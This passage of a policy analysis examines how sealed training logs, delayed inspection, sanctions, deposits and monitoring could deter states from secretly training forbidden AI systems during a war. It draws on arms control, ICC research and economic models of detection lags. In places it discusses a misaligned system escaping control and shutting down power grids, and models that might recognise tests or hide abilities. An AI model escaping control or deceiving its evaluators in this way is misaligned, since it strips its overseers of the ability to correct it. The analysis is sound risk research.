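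The governments that punished Iraq and Iran had strong reasons of their own to act. Iraq had attacked its neighbour and lost a war, and Iran's programme alarmed several powers. Neither country could retaliate on a scale that frightened the Security Council's permanent members. If A and B are rival great powers and the war ends in a draw, A will look more like the Soviet Union than Iraq.

Roberts reached a mixed verdict on the four decades after Ikle's article. The United States had joined more than 30 arms control measures, many of them with permanent bodies to handle disputes, and governments had learned more about when sanctions work. Yet Roberts found few examples of governments restoring a violator's compliance without a change of regime. North Korea, one of the more hopeful cases, has since become a clear failure. An American negotiator had credited sanctions with helping to bring about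 the 1994 agreement that froze its nuclear programme, but North Korea tested a nuclear bomb in 2006.

### How a costly threat gets bargained down

B may sincerely intend to punish A and still settle for a much lighter penalty. Sanctions would hurt B's own trade and would come too late to prevent the violation. Both governments might prefer an arrangement that hurts them less.

Suppose, again with invented figures, that sanctions would make A lose 10 and B lose 4. The two sides can avoid this combined loss of 14 if A pays B instead. If they split the saving equally, each ends up 7 better off than under sanctions, so A pays 3 instead of losing 10, and B receives 3 instead of losing 4. In general, a penalty that would make A lose *L* and B lose *c* shrinks to a payment of (*L* − *c*)/2, as long as *c* is smaller than *L*. If B would profit from punishing A, *c* is negative.

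| Effect on B of a penalty that costs A 10 | What A pays after bargaining |
|---|---|
| B loses 10 | 0 |
| B loses 4 | 3 |
| No effect on B | 5 |
| B gains 5 | 7.5 |
| B gains 10 | 10 |

A's leaders can work this out during the war. In the base case, B has to threaten a penalty 8.5 times the gain from cheating to deter A. If bargaining cuts every penalty to 30 percent of its announced size, as in the second row, B has to threaten a penalty 28 times the gain.

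B might hold out for more than the equal split assumed here, for example because it has similar agreements with other countries that would be watching to see whether it enforced this one. But the calculation could also overstate B's share, because it assumes A believes B would impose the sanctions if the talks broke down, and A would give B nothing if it thought B was bluffing.

In the bottom row, B gains exactly what A loses, so punishment wastes nothing and the two sides have nothing to save by bargaining. The agreement could create this situation by requiring each side to deposit something valuable in advance and forfeit it to the other if it cheats. Alternatively, it could make the penalty automatic, so that B never has to decide whether to impose it.

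### Automatic penalties and the return of UN sanctions on Iran

The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran included an automatic penalty called snapback. Any participant could complain to the Security Council about a serious breach, and the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member can normally protect a friendly state by vetoing sanctions, but under snapback a veto could only block the vote to keep them lifted.

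The snapback mechanism in the Iran nuclear deal worked as designed. France, Britain and Germany triggered it in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese opposition. But the mechanism depended on governments choosing to use it. Iran had been openly exceeding the deal's limits since 2019, and the three governments waited six years, hoping for a negotiated solution, before acting only weeks before the mechanism expired. An AI agreement would need a trigger that does not expire during a war.

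A snapback clause would also have to specify who keeps the right to use it. The United States tried to invoke snapback in 2020, two years after leaving the Iran nuclear deal, and most Security Council members replied that it no longer could. A and B might each claim that the other had abandoned their agreement by expelling the inspectors.

Enforcement has been harder to automate. The UN relies on each member state to carry out sanctions through its own laws, as Wasil and colleagues explain. In September 2026 the IAEA's board referred Iran to the Security Council for non-compliance, and the next day Russia and China resisted an effort to revive the committee that oversees the sanctions (Massoud, *Russia and China oppose push to reactivate UN Iran sanctions committee*, 2026). A week later they vetoed an American proposal to let UN experts keep monitoring the sanctions, although 11 of the Council's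 15 members supported it (Massoud, *Russia and China veto US draft to extend UN monitoring*, 2026). They maintain that all UN measures against Iran ended under the 2015 deal (Nichols, *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran*, 2026), but the sanctions remain legally in force (i24NEWS, *Russia and China block the extension of sanctions monitoring against Iran*, 2026).

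The return of sanctions also did not persuade Iran to open its bombed nuclear sites. It is hard to tell how much this shows about automatic penalties, because the United States and Israel attacked Iran again five months later, giving it other reasons to refuse. But the case suggests that snapback can make the formal penalty nearly certain while its actual severity depends on governments that may oppose it.

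### Deposits

A deposit avoids much of this difficulty, because the custodian already holds what the violator stands to lose. A and B could each place money or other assets with a neutral country, which would return them after a clean inspection and hand them to the other side after a finding of guilt. If this made the penalty certain, the deposit in the base case would have to be 4.2 times the gain from cheating, down from 8.5. If a side also forfeited its deposit by refusing to open its logs, the figure would fall to 2.1.

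The second rule matters even more for a state that expects to win. Without a deposit, deterring A from cheating that would raise its chance of victory from 0.2 to 0.9 required a penalty of 47 times the value of victory. With assets in neutral hands, refusing would be costly even after a victory, so a deposit of about 1.5 times that value would be enough. If cheating raised the chance only to 0.4, a deposit of about 0.4 times the value would be enough.

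That is a great improvement in theory, but even 0.4 times the value of winning a major war is more than most governments would deposit. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments froze about $300 billion of Russian central bank reserves. Russia had invaded despite keeping that money where they could freeze it, perhaps because it didn't expect them to. The governments holding the money then argued for years about whether they could lawfully confiscate it, so a deposit agreement should settle the terms of forfeiture at the start. The custodian would also have to withstand pressure from a country that had just won a war.

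Chips might make a better deposit than money. If A kept a large share of its chips in a neutral country, losing them would both punish A and reduce its ability to use the forbidden system, which seems to be the only practical sort of restoration. However, the chips would be much less useful to A during the war, since it could hardly run secret military work in somebody else's data centre. Any deposit also gives an honest state more to lose if its logs burn in an air raid, since a mistaken finding could make it forfeit the whole deposit.

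### Leniency for those who confess

The agreement could also promise a smaller penalty to a state that admits its violation before anyone opens the logs. Suppose A used undeclared chips, inspectors have a 30 percent chance of finding them, and half of all findings lead to a penalty. Once an inspection is certain, A's expected penalty for staying silent is 15 percent of the full penalty. It will confess only if the reduced penalty is smaller than that.

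If A were offered a lighter penalty for confessing, B would learn about the system sooner and with less argument. The offer wouldn't make A's leaders more afraid to cheat, because they could stay silent or confess, whichever they expected to harm them less. A generous offer would make cheating more attractive.

Competition authorities have had success against cartels by offering leniency, commonly immunity for the first company to confess. A company's confession incriminates its partners, so each has reason to confess before the others do. But one country's confession would reveal its own training run and prove nothing about another's, so countries would not have the same reason to confess first.

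A's engineers, its chip suppliers and perhaps its allies could incriminate it. If promises of immunity persuaded enough of them to talk that the chance of finding a run on undeclared chips rose from 30 to 60 percent, the penalty needed to deter A would fall from about 23 times the gain to 11. These witnesses should have to give their evidence to an inspectorate that reports to all parties, because the Unit 731 bargain gave one government's intelligence service both the data and a reason to keep it secret. Engineers who stayed in A would also need protection from their own government, which B could not provide if that government survived the war.

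## Whether wartime leaders are moved by a penalty years away

A heavy penalty can fail to deter if it is too far in the future. The base case discounts penalties by 10 percent a year, so one that is five years away keeps 59 percent of its weight. That rate reflects only impatience, but leaders may also expect to be out of office by the time the penalty arrives. If A's leader sees a one-in-five chance of losing power each year and doesn't care what happens to a successor's government, the weight falls to 19 percent, and the penalty needed to deter rises from 8.5 to about 26 times the gain.

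A leader can also escape a personal penalty through old age. Erich Honecker, who ruled East Germany until 1989, went on trial in 1992 over killings at its border. He was 80 and had liver cancer, and the courts released him two months later.

People also don't always discount the future at a steady rate. Many discount anything that isn't immediate but care little whether it comes in two years or five. If a leader thinks this way, a shorter war would do little to strengthen the threat of a postwar penalty.

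### Leaders who expect to fall if they lose

A leader who is losing a war may have no political future to protect. *Conflict, Agency, and Gambling for Resurrection* (Downs and Rocke, 1994) models a head of state who knows more about a foreign conflict than the public does. Citizens cannot easily tell whether a war was a reasonable decision, so they may remove leaders who lose. That discourages some reckless wars, but it also encourages recklessness once a war is going badly, because a leader who will lose office anyway has little personal reason to fear a bigger defeat.

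Suppose A's leader values staying in power at 10 and losing it at 0. Accepting a bad peace now leaves a 10 percent chance of staying, worth 1. Fighting on with a forbidden AI system offers a 25 percent chance of victory, worth 2.5, and a 75 percent chance of ruin for the country. To make the gamble unattractive, the prospect of exposure would have to lower the value of ruin to the leader by more than 2. But by then the leader has fallen and may be in prison, abroad or dead. Sanctions on A would barely affect such a person, and a foreign trial might add little to what people at home had already done.

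The strength of this temptation may depend on the type of government. Goemans, a political scientist who studies how wars end, argues that democracies prefer to leave a war they are not winning in order to appease the public, and that autocracies do the same to avoid an overthrow. The dangerous cases are mixed regimes, where several groups compete for power but much of the population has no share in it. Their leaders see little extra risk in continuing a losing war and hoping for a change of fortune.

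Imperial Germany had an elected parliament with little control over the Kaiser or the army. In January 1917 its leaders decided to let submarines sink neutral ships without warning. They knew this would probably bring the United States into the war, but hoped to starve Britain into surrender first. The United States declared war in April, and Germany lost the war the following year.

Leaders have reason to fear how they leave office. In data that Goemans collected, about 8 percent of leaders who left in a regular manner, such as by losing an election, later suffered exile, prison or death, compared with 80 percent of those who left irregularly, as in a coup. These figures cover all departures, not only those that followed a lost war.

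Kubota, Hidaka and Yukawa (2022), in *The Post-Exile Fate of Leaders*, object to counting exile as a punishment because they found that leaders' lives in exile varied enormously and that exile did not generally punish them. The Kaiser, for instance, fled to the Netherlands, which refused to hand him over for trial, and he lived there until his death in 1941. If leaders often survive defeat, they have more to lose from later exposure than the 80 percent figure suggests.

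Delayed inspection may not deter either kind of leader. Leaders who expect to survive a stalemate have reason to care about a later penalty, but their government can turn inspectors away. Those who expect to lose power cannot keep inspectors out, but they may not care what the inspectors find.

The threat probably works best early in a war. International Crisis Group, which studies armed conflicts, similarly says that international prosecutions could restrain a leader who doesn't face an existential threat, but may cause an abusive leader to dig in when a conflict is under way and the crimes have already happened. However, A's leaders can reconsider at any point in the war, and a forbidden run on the declared chips could take less than two weeks, so the threat has to deter them even in the worst month of the fighting.

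### Experiments on delayed punishment

NIJ's *Five Things About Deterrence* (2016), a summary from the US Justice Department's research agency, describes the certainty of being caught as a "vastly more powerful deterrent" to crime than the punishment. Nagin's *Deterrence* also concludes that the certainty of apprehension deters people more than the severity of the consequences.

In the deterrence condition, by contrast, doubling the penalty works exactly as well as doubling the chance of detection. If governments resemble the people in these studies, doubling the penalty works less well, and threatening a penalty of 8.5 or 26 times the gain to make up for an uncertain inspection would rely on the weaker kind of threat. Governments may respond differently because a cabinet, unlike most burglars, has staff to work out what sanctions would cost.

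There is less evidence about delay. In *Swiftness and Delay of Punishment*, Dušek and Traxler (2024) surveyed scholars who had published on crime in leading journals. Of these, 48 percent thought that speed of punishment played a major role in deterrence, but 35 percent knew of no evidence on the question and another 22 percent said the evidence was scarce. A programme in Hawaii gave people on probation a few days in jail immediately after each violation, and its first results were encouraging. But it changed the certainty and severity of punishment as well as its speed, and later trials elsewhere failed to reproduce the results.

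Buckenmaier, Dimant and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Institutions and Effective Deterrence*, isolated the effect of delay in a laboratory experiment at Harvard. Their 296 participants guessed which card a computer had drawn from a deck of 32, and had four chances to cheat by looking at the card first. Cheating paid more on average, about 6.5 units against 4.2, but carried a 25 percent chance of detection. Detected cheaters paid a fine of 10 units and sat out a round. Cheating could also reduce a donation to charity. The researchers varied when cheaters learned whether they had been caught and when they paid the penalty.

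| When cheaters learned the result | When the penalty came | Share of opportunities on which people cheated |
|---|---|---|
| At once | Next round | 38.2% |
| At once | Three rounds after cheating | 53.2% |
| Two rounds after cheating | Three rounds after cheating | 50.4% |
| Two rounds after cheating | Five rounds after cheating | 37.5% |

People cheated least in the last row, where the penalty came latest, although ordinary discounting predicts the most cheating there. Buckenmaier and colleagues suggest that waiting for a verdict is unpleasant in itself. They also cite a tax experiment in which people complied more when they had to wait for an audit result.

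This is encouraging for delayed inspection, because A's leaders would also spend the war not knowing whether anyone would catch them. But it is weak evidence about how a government would feel over several years, because the suspense lasted only a few minutes. The session took about 45 minutes, and each unit was worth ten cents. When the researchers analysed men and women separately, the differences were statistically significant only for women. Participants also knew that an investigation would follow each act of cheating, whereas A's leaders could hope to prevent one.

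Dušek and Traxler studied longer delays and real offences, using data from speed cameras in Říčany, a town near Prague, where most tickets carried a fine of about $40. When the system started, a backlog delayed some of the 14,250 tickets by up to three months. Later the town let the researchers randomise the order in which officials processed another 11,250, so that some went out within four days and others typically after two to four weeks. Drivers were 34 to 44 percent less likely to speed after receiving a ticket, and the delay made no detectable difference. But when a ticket arrived four or more weeks late, the share of drivers who paid on time fell by 7 to 9 percent.

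The researchers' explanation is that any ticket teaches drivers that the cameras work, while a late one also suggests that the office chasing unpaid fines is slow. The finding on speeding concerns people who have already been punished and might offend again, whereas A's leaders would be deciding whether to cheat for the first time, perhaps the only time that matters. The finding on payment may be more relevant to them, since they too would judge the enforcers by their record. If other states had waited years for an inspection that never came, A's leaders would take the threat less seriously.

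### What the International Criminal Court has deterred

Research on the International Criminal Court (ICC), founded in 2002, offers evidence from actual wars. The court tries individuals for atrocities, often many years after the crimes. The analogy with AI is loose because most of the research concerns civil wars and the killing of civilians.

Jo and Simmons (2017), in *Can the International Criminal Court Deter Atrocity?*, corrected part of their study from a year earlier. The study counted deliberate killings of civilians by 101 states with a history of civil war since 1945, and by 264 rebel groups, between 1989 and 2011. Governments that had joined the International Criminal Court killed about 47 percent fewer civilians than those that had not, after adjusting for regime type, ongoing civil war and other factors. One more action a year by the court's prosecutor, such as opening an investigation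 anywhere in the world, was associated with about 43 percent fewer government killings.

States choose whether to join the court, so some may have joined because they were already becoming less violent. The study includes several tests for this, but they cannot rule it out. The correction removed duplicate entries for some rebels. In the corrected data, joining the court was associated with roughly 70 percent more killing by rebels. The prosecutor's actions still seemed to restrain rebels, but the result was only marginally significant. The findings on governments did not change.

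Later work has complicated those findings too. Dancy (2024), in *International Punishment, Expression, and Atrocity Prevention*, reviews a study of African civil wars that found signs of deterrence among rebels but not governments, perhaps because rebels are easier to arrest. Another study found that the court's interventions may have made sexual violence by government forces worse. If deterrence depends on the risk of arrest, the threat will be weakest against leaders like A's, who control a state and an army.

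The timing of the effects is also a problem for sealed logs. In Libya, according to one study that Dancy reviews, armed groups behaved better immediately after the court issued statements and arrest warrants. In Kenya, joining the court had little visible effect on state forces, but killings declined after the court opened an investigation. These were public actions in the middle of a crisis, and sealed logs would produce nothing comparable until the war was over.

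Dancy's own statistical analysis is more favourable to late punishment. Countries whose nationals had received more and longer sentences from international courts went on to have less atrocity-level violence. Dancy thinks the courts reduce violence mainly by expressing norms, and only in some situations by frightening people. Norms would probably help an AI agreement less, at least at first, because most people already believe that massacring civilians is wrong, but few have moral feelings about training a model with more than 10^26 operations.

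### Guilty logs as a reason to keep fighting

The threat of punishment may also prolong a war. In a 2017 study, later summarised in Just Security's *International Criminal Court Intervention in Civil Wars* (2025), Prorok examined conflicts between governments and rebels in 48 countries during the ICC's first eleven years and found no evidence that the court's involvement helped to end them. Its involvement lengthened wars when leaders had little to fear at home. The prospect of imprisonment in The Hague added little deterrent for leaders who already expected domestic enemies to execute or torture them.

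Joseph Kony, who led a rebel army in Uganda, stayed away from the signing of a peace agreement in April 2008 because he feared arrest on an ICC warrant. Amnesty is a common bargaining tool, and the court had also weakened it because it would not recognise Uganda's offer. But a warrant can occasionally help to end a war. Bosco Ntaganda, a Congolese rebel leader, walked into the US embassy in Rwanda in 2013 and asked to be sent to the court, apparently because rivals in his own group threatened his life.

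*The Double Bind of International Justice* (Kim, 2026) explains in more detail how this works for rebels, many of whom have bases abroad. Using data on civil wars from 1946 to 2023, Kim finds that wars end sooner when rebels risk prosecution abroad but can still negotiate immunity at home, although these rebels also attack more civilians to strengthen their bargaining position. When rebels risk prosecution in both places, they fight longer but kill fewer civilians. Kim concludes that legal pressure rarely both shortens wars and reduces atrocities.

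Kim also quotes an objection by Jo and Simmons, who find it odd to argue that the court is too weak to deter crimes but frightening enough to prolong wars. The deterrence condition shows how both could be true. Suppose A's leaders would gain 5 from cheating and the penalty is 25. At the start of the war, the base-case product is 0.118, so the penalty counts for only about 3 and they cheat. Two years later, B offers a ceasefire on condition that inspectors open the logs immediately. Inspection is now certain and immediate, so the product rises to 0.4 and the same penalty counts for 10. A's leaders have already had the gain from cheating, so they will keep fighting unless peace on those terms is otherwise worth at least 10 more to them than continuing the war.

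B could drop its demand for the logs to get a ceasefire, but if A's leaders expected this, the threat would be weaker from the start. B could instead promise not to prosecute the leaders and penalize only the state, for instance by limiting its chips. That would make peace easier, but a leader who expects to lose office would have little reason to fear the penalty. A deposit would help somewhat if A forfeited it by missing a fixed inspection date, because A could not then protect the money by continuing the war.

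### Stored samples in sport

Athletes have faced delayed inspection for years. Anti-doping authorities keep urine and blood samples, currently for up to ten years, so that laboratories can retest them with better methods. Retests of samples from the 2008 and 2012 Summer Olympics exposed well over a hundred athletes who had originally seemed clean. The 2012 samples alone revealed more than 70 violations, and athletes lost about 30 medals. Many of those caught had used old steroids that laboratories could by then detect for much longer after the last dose.

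Athletes at the 2012 London Games had been warned by the case of Rashid Ramzi, a runner for Bahrain who lost his 2008 gold medal in 2009 after a retest. Some doped anyway, but their number doesn't measure how many others the prospect of a retest deterred. No study seems to have isolated the deterrent effect of storing samples. Doing so would be hard because storage covers all Olympic athletes and ordinary testing has improved at the same time.

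The authorities also had custody of those samples, whereas B would not have custody of A's logs. When Russia hosted the 2014 Winter Olympics in Sochi, Russian officials opened supposedly tamper-proof bottles at night and replaced the urine inside. The scheme became public in 2016 because Grigory Rodchenkov, the director of the Russian laboratory, had fled to the United States and described it to journalists. Investigators then found scratches inside the bottle caps. The seals had preserved evidence of tampering, but investigators looked for it only after an insider described the scheme.

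### The people who would do the work

Rodchenkov had helped to run the scheme and left Russia after an earlier inquiry implicated him. The prospect of exposure years later might similarly influence A's engineers and executives, even if it doesn't influence the head of government. They gain less from the forbidden system, and many will still be working long after the war.

Suppose an engineer would earn a bonus of one year's salary for joining the covert project, but would lose a foreign career worth ten years' salary if exposed and punished. With the base-case product of 0.118, the expected penalty is about 1.2 years' salary, just enough to make the engineer refuse. A's leader faces the same odds but might be trying to save a government, and that gain could outweigh the expected penalty.

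But the engineer must also fear A's government. If refusing brings an expected loss of two years' salary through dismissal or prison, joining is worth 3 and the later penalty no longer deters the engineer. A's threat is immediate, so open refusal is unlikely in wartime. Engineers might instead work slowly, keep private copies of records or look for a chance to leave.

A few such people could make detection much more likely. If 200 people know about the project and each has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is 87 percent. With 50 people, it is 39 percent. These figures assume that people decide independently, which is doubtful when they share the same patriotism and fear the same secret police. But A's leaders would still have to allow for the risk, so subordinates' fear of later exposure could help deter the leaders too.

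Company executives may own assets abroad and hope to sell to foreign customers after the war, but they also depend on government contracts and permits. An American court at Nuremberg sentenced the industrialist Alfried Krupp, whose company had used slave labour, to 12 years in prison and took his property. The American authorities released him in 1951, less than three years later, and gave the property back. An executive who knew that history might expect to be forgiven once the victors needed industry again.

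Engineers sometimes face punishment before their superiors do. James Liang, who began working in 2006 on software that helped Volkswagen cheat in American emissions tests, received a 40-month prison sentence in the United States in 2017. Martin Winterkorn, the company's chief executive when the scandal broke, did not go on criminal trial in Germany until 2024. This happened in peacetime, and American prosecutors could reach Liang because he lived in the United States. Most of A's engineers would be in their own country, protected by a government that might have ordered their work.

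West Germany once tried to influence subordinates in a hostile state by recording abuses for later prosecution. In 1961, a few months after East Germany built the Berlin Wall, it opened an office in Salzgitter to document shootings at the border and other abuses. Courts were to use the evidence if Germany reunited, and officials hoped that this prospect would make guards hesitate. The office recorded more than 40,000 suspected crimes, and Erich Honecker, the East German leader, demanded its closure in 1980. But guards shot dead a man at the Wall as late as February 1989, and nobody knows how many other guards aimed to miss. After reunification the courts convicted many guards, though most received suspended sentences.

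Leaders sometimes warn their own subordinates that they could be prosecuted. Dancy recounts that in 2002 the Afghan warlord Abdul Rashid Dostum called his ninety commanders together to tell them that the ICC might one day prosecute them. This does not show that the commanders behaved better afterwards. *War is Governance*, a legal analysis of the laws of war, explains why a government might want outside pressure on its own forces. Civilian leaders must delegate fighting to commanders whose interests differ from theirs, and external monitoring can help to discipline those commanders. A's head of government might likewise honour the agreement but fear that the army would start a covert project without permission. Sealed logs would make such a project harder to hide from A's own government.

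The agreement could strengthen this effect by requiring a named official to approve every large training run and recording each approval in the sealed log. The official could not later claim ignorance, and might demand written orders from superiors. A's leaders could respond by promising pardons, or by dividing the project so that few engineers knew its purpose. But a pardon from A would not bind foreign courts, so anyone who relied on it might never be able to travel abroad safely.

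## When detection comes after a misaligned system has been built

Leaders, engineers and officials can weigh a future penalty while deciding whether to build a forbidden system. Once the system exists, no penalty aimed at them changes what it does. This matters most for a misaligned system, one that pursues aims its developers did not intend and may resist correction. If A's system escapes A's control in the second year of the war and shuts down power grids in both countries, inspectors who open the logs in the third year can only work out how it happened.

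### Discouraging an attempt and interrupting it

Delayed inspection can discourage a state from starting a forbidden project but, with one narrow exception, cannot interrupt a project that has started.

Nuclear inspectors try to detect the diversion of nuclear material early enough to interrupt bomb-making. The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement calls for "timely detection" of diversion, and for deterring it through the risk of early detection. What counts as timely depends on how quickly a state could turn the material into bomb components. The agency aims to detect a loss of low-enriched uranium within a year, and a loss of 8 kg of fresh plutonium, which it counts as enough for a bomb, within a month. But plutonium metal can be converted in about a week, so the agency could meet its goal and still be too late to interrupt the conversion.

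The IAEA's older inspections concentrated on declared sites and repeatedly missed secret ones, according to Baker, and Iraq came close to building a bomb. But nuclear programmes have been slow enough that, in every such case, the state gave up the programme or others discovered it before it had produced a weapon.

A training run may not leave that much time. A's 100,000 declared chips could reach the agreed limit in under twelve days, so inspectors would have to find the run and get A to stop it before then. If A used only 1,500 hidden chips, the same run would take about 25 months. If the war ended after 18 months, the run would be unfinished, and inspectors who found it promptly could still interrupt it. But this slower case is the exception, and a government in a hurry would use its declared chips instead.

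Detection also has to lead to a response. Gan cites an American government assessment of the START nuclear treaty. The assessment distinguished three tasks: collecting information, judging how much a violation matters, and having countermeasures ready in time. Sealed logs help with the first two tasks.

Some proposed hardware could interrupt a forbidden run with no inspector present. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, discuss AI chips with an added security processor that could prove what the chip had done and enforce rules about what it may do. Such a chip could refuse a forbidden job during a war and disable itself if anyone tampered with it. But Aarne and Petrie warn that one bloc might exploit deliberate flaws in the licensing mechanism to restrict the other bloc's chips. A government at war would have good reason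 to fear this and might remove the security processors. Aarne and Petrie assume that other states could deter detectable tampering by threatening retaliation. If nobody could detect the tampering until after the war, that threat would have the same weaknesses as the threat behind sealed logs.

### How a hidden lead grows

Two economic models from late 2026 show how delay affects restraint. Neither is about war, so they apply here only by analogy. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two competing firms, though they think their results might also apply to the United States and China.

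Each firm chooses how fast to advance, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (full speed). Safety research advances at a fixed speed *g*, between 0 and 1. There is no danger as long as the more advanced firm stays within what safety research can handle. Beyond that point, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. The careful course is for both to advance at speed *g*.

Suppose that each firm's newest capabilities stay hidden for a time *L*. A firm that secretly switches to full speed gains 1 − *g* on its rival in each unit of time, so its lead is *L*(1 − *g*) by the time the rival notices. The rival can then switch to full speed too, but the lead won't shrink because both firms will be moving at the same speed. If safety research moves half as fast as full-speed development, a two-year lag gives the cheater a one-year lead, and a four-year lag gives it a two-year lead.

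Whether such a lead is worth having depends on how dangerous it is to get ahead of safety research. The table applies Fudenberg and Koh's formula to invented figures. In this example, a year of full-speed progress raises a firm's profits by 30 percent and lowers its rival's by 25 percent, firms discount the future at 10 percent a year, and *g* is one half. All rates compound continuously, and the risk of disaster is the same however far a firm goes beyond the safe level.

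| Yearly risk of disaster once AI outruns safety research | Longest lag at which mutual restraint can hold |
|---|---|
| 2% | None |
| 3% | 6 months |
| 5% | 2.6 years |
| 10% | 8.9 years |
| 15% or more | Any |

If the yearly risk is 2 percent, it is too small to restrain the firms, however quickly they would discover cheating. At 15 percent, each firm holds back without any threat, provided it expects the other to do the same. Between these levels, firms hold back partly because cheating would start a race, so the speed of discovery matters. If A and B fought for two years and then argued about access for another two, a run that began on the first day would stay hidden for four years. In this example, that delay is too long to deter cheating if the yearly risk is 5 percent.

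The model differs from A and B's war in two important ways. In the model, a hidden system brings no benefit and poses no danger until its owner deploys it. A would use its system as soon as it could, so both the military gain and the danger would begin during the war. The only penalty in the model is also the rival's return to racing, and a heavy postwar penalty could make a longer lag tolerable.

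Fudenberg and Koh suggest shortening the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow each firm's internal work. Experts from a neutral country could in principle do this during a war, if A and B would admit them to laboratories that were probably doing military research.

### A response window that closes

In Gan's model, two countries pause frontier development, and each complies if a secret advance has at least a 32 percent chance of being discovered within the response window. That window shrinks as computing power grows, which eventually makes the pause impossible to sustain.

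Let *m* be the average number of times a month that monitoring would reveal a breach in progress. The chance of at least one finding in a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*), which reaches 32 percent when *m* × *w* is about 0.383. Halving the window therefore doubles the monitoring needed. In Gan's units, monitoring lowers each country's payoff by 27 × *m* and the pause is worth 1.5 more to each than an open race, so neither will accept an *m* above about 0.0556. At that limit the window must be at least 0.383 / 0.0556, or 6.89 months.

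The window is the time the follower would need to catch up with the paused leader. It falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.6 months at month 12 and 6.89 months at month 18.9. From then on, enough monitoring to deter cheating would cost more than the pause is worth.

That date depends heavily on inputs Gan chose for illustration. Halving the cost of monitoring moves it to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out a pause from the start. If a government needs two months to restart its own programme, the date becomes month 10.9. A verified promise to match each other's safety research extends it to month 25.5. The results are worst for closely matched rivals. A follower that is six months behind but has as much computing power as the leader could catch up in 4.4 months, so no pause could start at the original monitoring cost.

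Gan also assumes that findings are always true, that the leader's own cheating would take 12 months to become decisive, and that overtaking the paused leader is itself decisive. The last assumption is debatable, because in the example the leader would restart on schedule and still be the first to build AI better than top human experts.

The longest response window in these variations is 18 months. A and B's war lasts two years, so a secret project that began on the first day of the war would outlast the window even if inspectors arrived on the day of the ceasefire. A and B also went to war in the third year of their agreement, by which time the pause in Gan's main example would already be unsustainable.

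By the same formula, interrupting cheating is much harder than deterring it. Monitoring at the 32 percent level would miss about two thirds of secret advances. Stopping 95 percent of them would take nearly eight times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. The burden on each country would then be about 6.7, more than four times what it gains from the pause. If some governments cheat out of error or desperation, an agreement designed only to deter will stop few of them.

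### War lengths and AI forecasts

Wars between states vary widely in length. The 1991 Gulf War lasted six weeks, the Korean War three years, the First World War just over four and the Iran–Iraq War nearly eight. Inspectors may then need years more, as they did in Iraq after the Gulf War. Even a short war can therefore delay detection by longer than any window in Gan's model.

Forecasters disagree about how far AI could advance in that time. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) expect 2027 to bring AI that a company would prefer to the world's best human AI researchers, unless developers deliberately slow down. They give a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The AI Futures Project published both this forecast and Plan A.

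Lifland and colleagues' main evidence is an estimate by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, that the AI company Anthropic is now making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. Three months earlier, even in their most aggressive forecast, the chance of so large a speed-up from AI by November 2026 was less than 4 percent. They call their analysis of why their forecasting model went wrong highly preliminary.

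The researcher Ege Erdil expects slower progress. In a debate that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, Erdil gave 2040 as a median date for full automation, but also gave about a 20 percent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. A two-year war that began in December 2026 would end just before then, so even on this slower forecast, the chance that such a system would be built during the war is hard to dismiss.

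These forecasts assume that companies develop AI freely in peacetime. An agreement would slow them down, and a project confined to hidden chips would be much slower still, as Plan A assumes. The more relevant case is a belligerent that takes over its declared chips when AI can already do much of the research. Gan reports the AI Futures Project's forecasts of the time between AI that automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts. The medians range from 9 to 18 months, which would fit inside A and B's war. The same forecasts give a one-in-ten chance that it takes longer than 3.6 years, or longer than 15.5 years in the slowest forecast. In those cases, postwar inspectors might arrive before A had finished.

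### Whether anyone could tell that a system was safe

A forbidden system would not necessarily be misaligned. But A's engineers might be unable to tell, because even the leading companies cannot confidently rule out misalignment.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that the company's models were very unlikely to have severe misalignment that affected all their behaviour and that the company had not noticed. It acknowledged that the models might recognise tests more often than the company believed, and might have stronger hidden abilities. The company rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in high-stakes settings as low, up from very low in February, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

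Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined that argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. They worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but removed nothing from it.

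METR had much more access when it assessed the danger that AI would speed up AI research. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of July 2026 was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

The difficulty extends beyond one company. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system would try to undermine human control. Companies report alignment test results, but it is hard to know whether training has only taught the models to pass the tests.

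All this is discouraging for a wartime project. If the main reason to consider present systems safe is that their capabilities are limited, that reason will not apply to a system powerful enough to win a war. A would also be working in secret, in a hurry, and without outside reviewers.

### The risk that deterrence leaves behind

Suppose, with invented figures, that A and B each have a 60 percent chance of building a dangerous system during the war, and that each such system has a 20 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. Each state then has a 12 percent chance of causing one. The chance that at least one of them does is 1 − 0.88², or about 23 percent.

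If the prospect of inspection halves each state's chance of building the system, from 60 to 30 percent, each has a 6 percent chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does so falls to 1 − 0.94², or about 12 percent. This calculation treats the two decisions as independent. If A and B always made the same choice, the chance would be about 22 percent without the prospect of inspection and 11 percent with it, so the assumption makes little difference.

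If sealed logs could halve the risk of a catastrophe, they would be worth a lot of money. But the remaining 12 percent comes from systems that a government built despite the prospect of inspection, and later inspection cannot undo a catastrophe that has already happened. The table shows how the total risk changes under other assumptions.

| Situation | Chance of at least one catastrophe |
|---|---|
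| No deterrence | 23% |
| Deterrence halves each state's chance of building | 12% |
| The same, and live monitoring interrupts half of the remaining projects | 6% |
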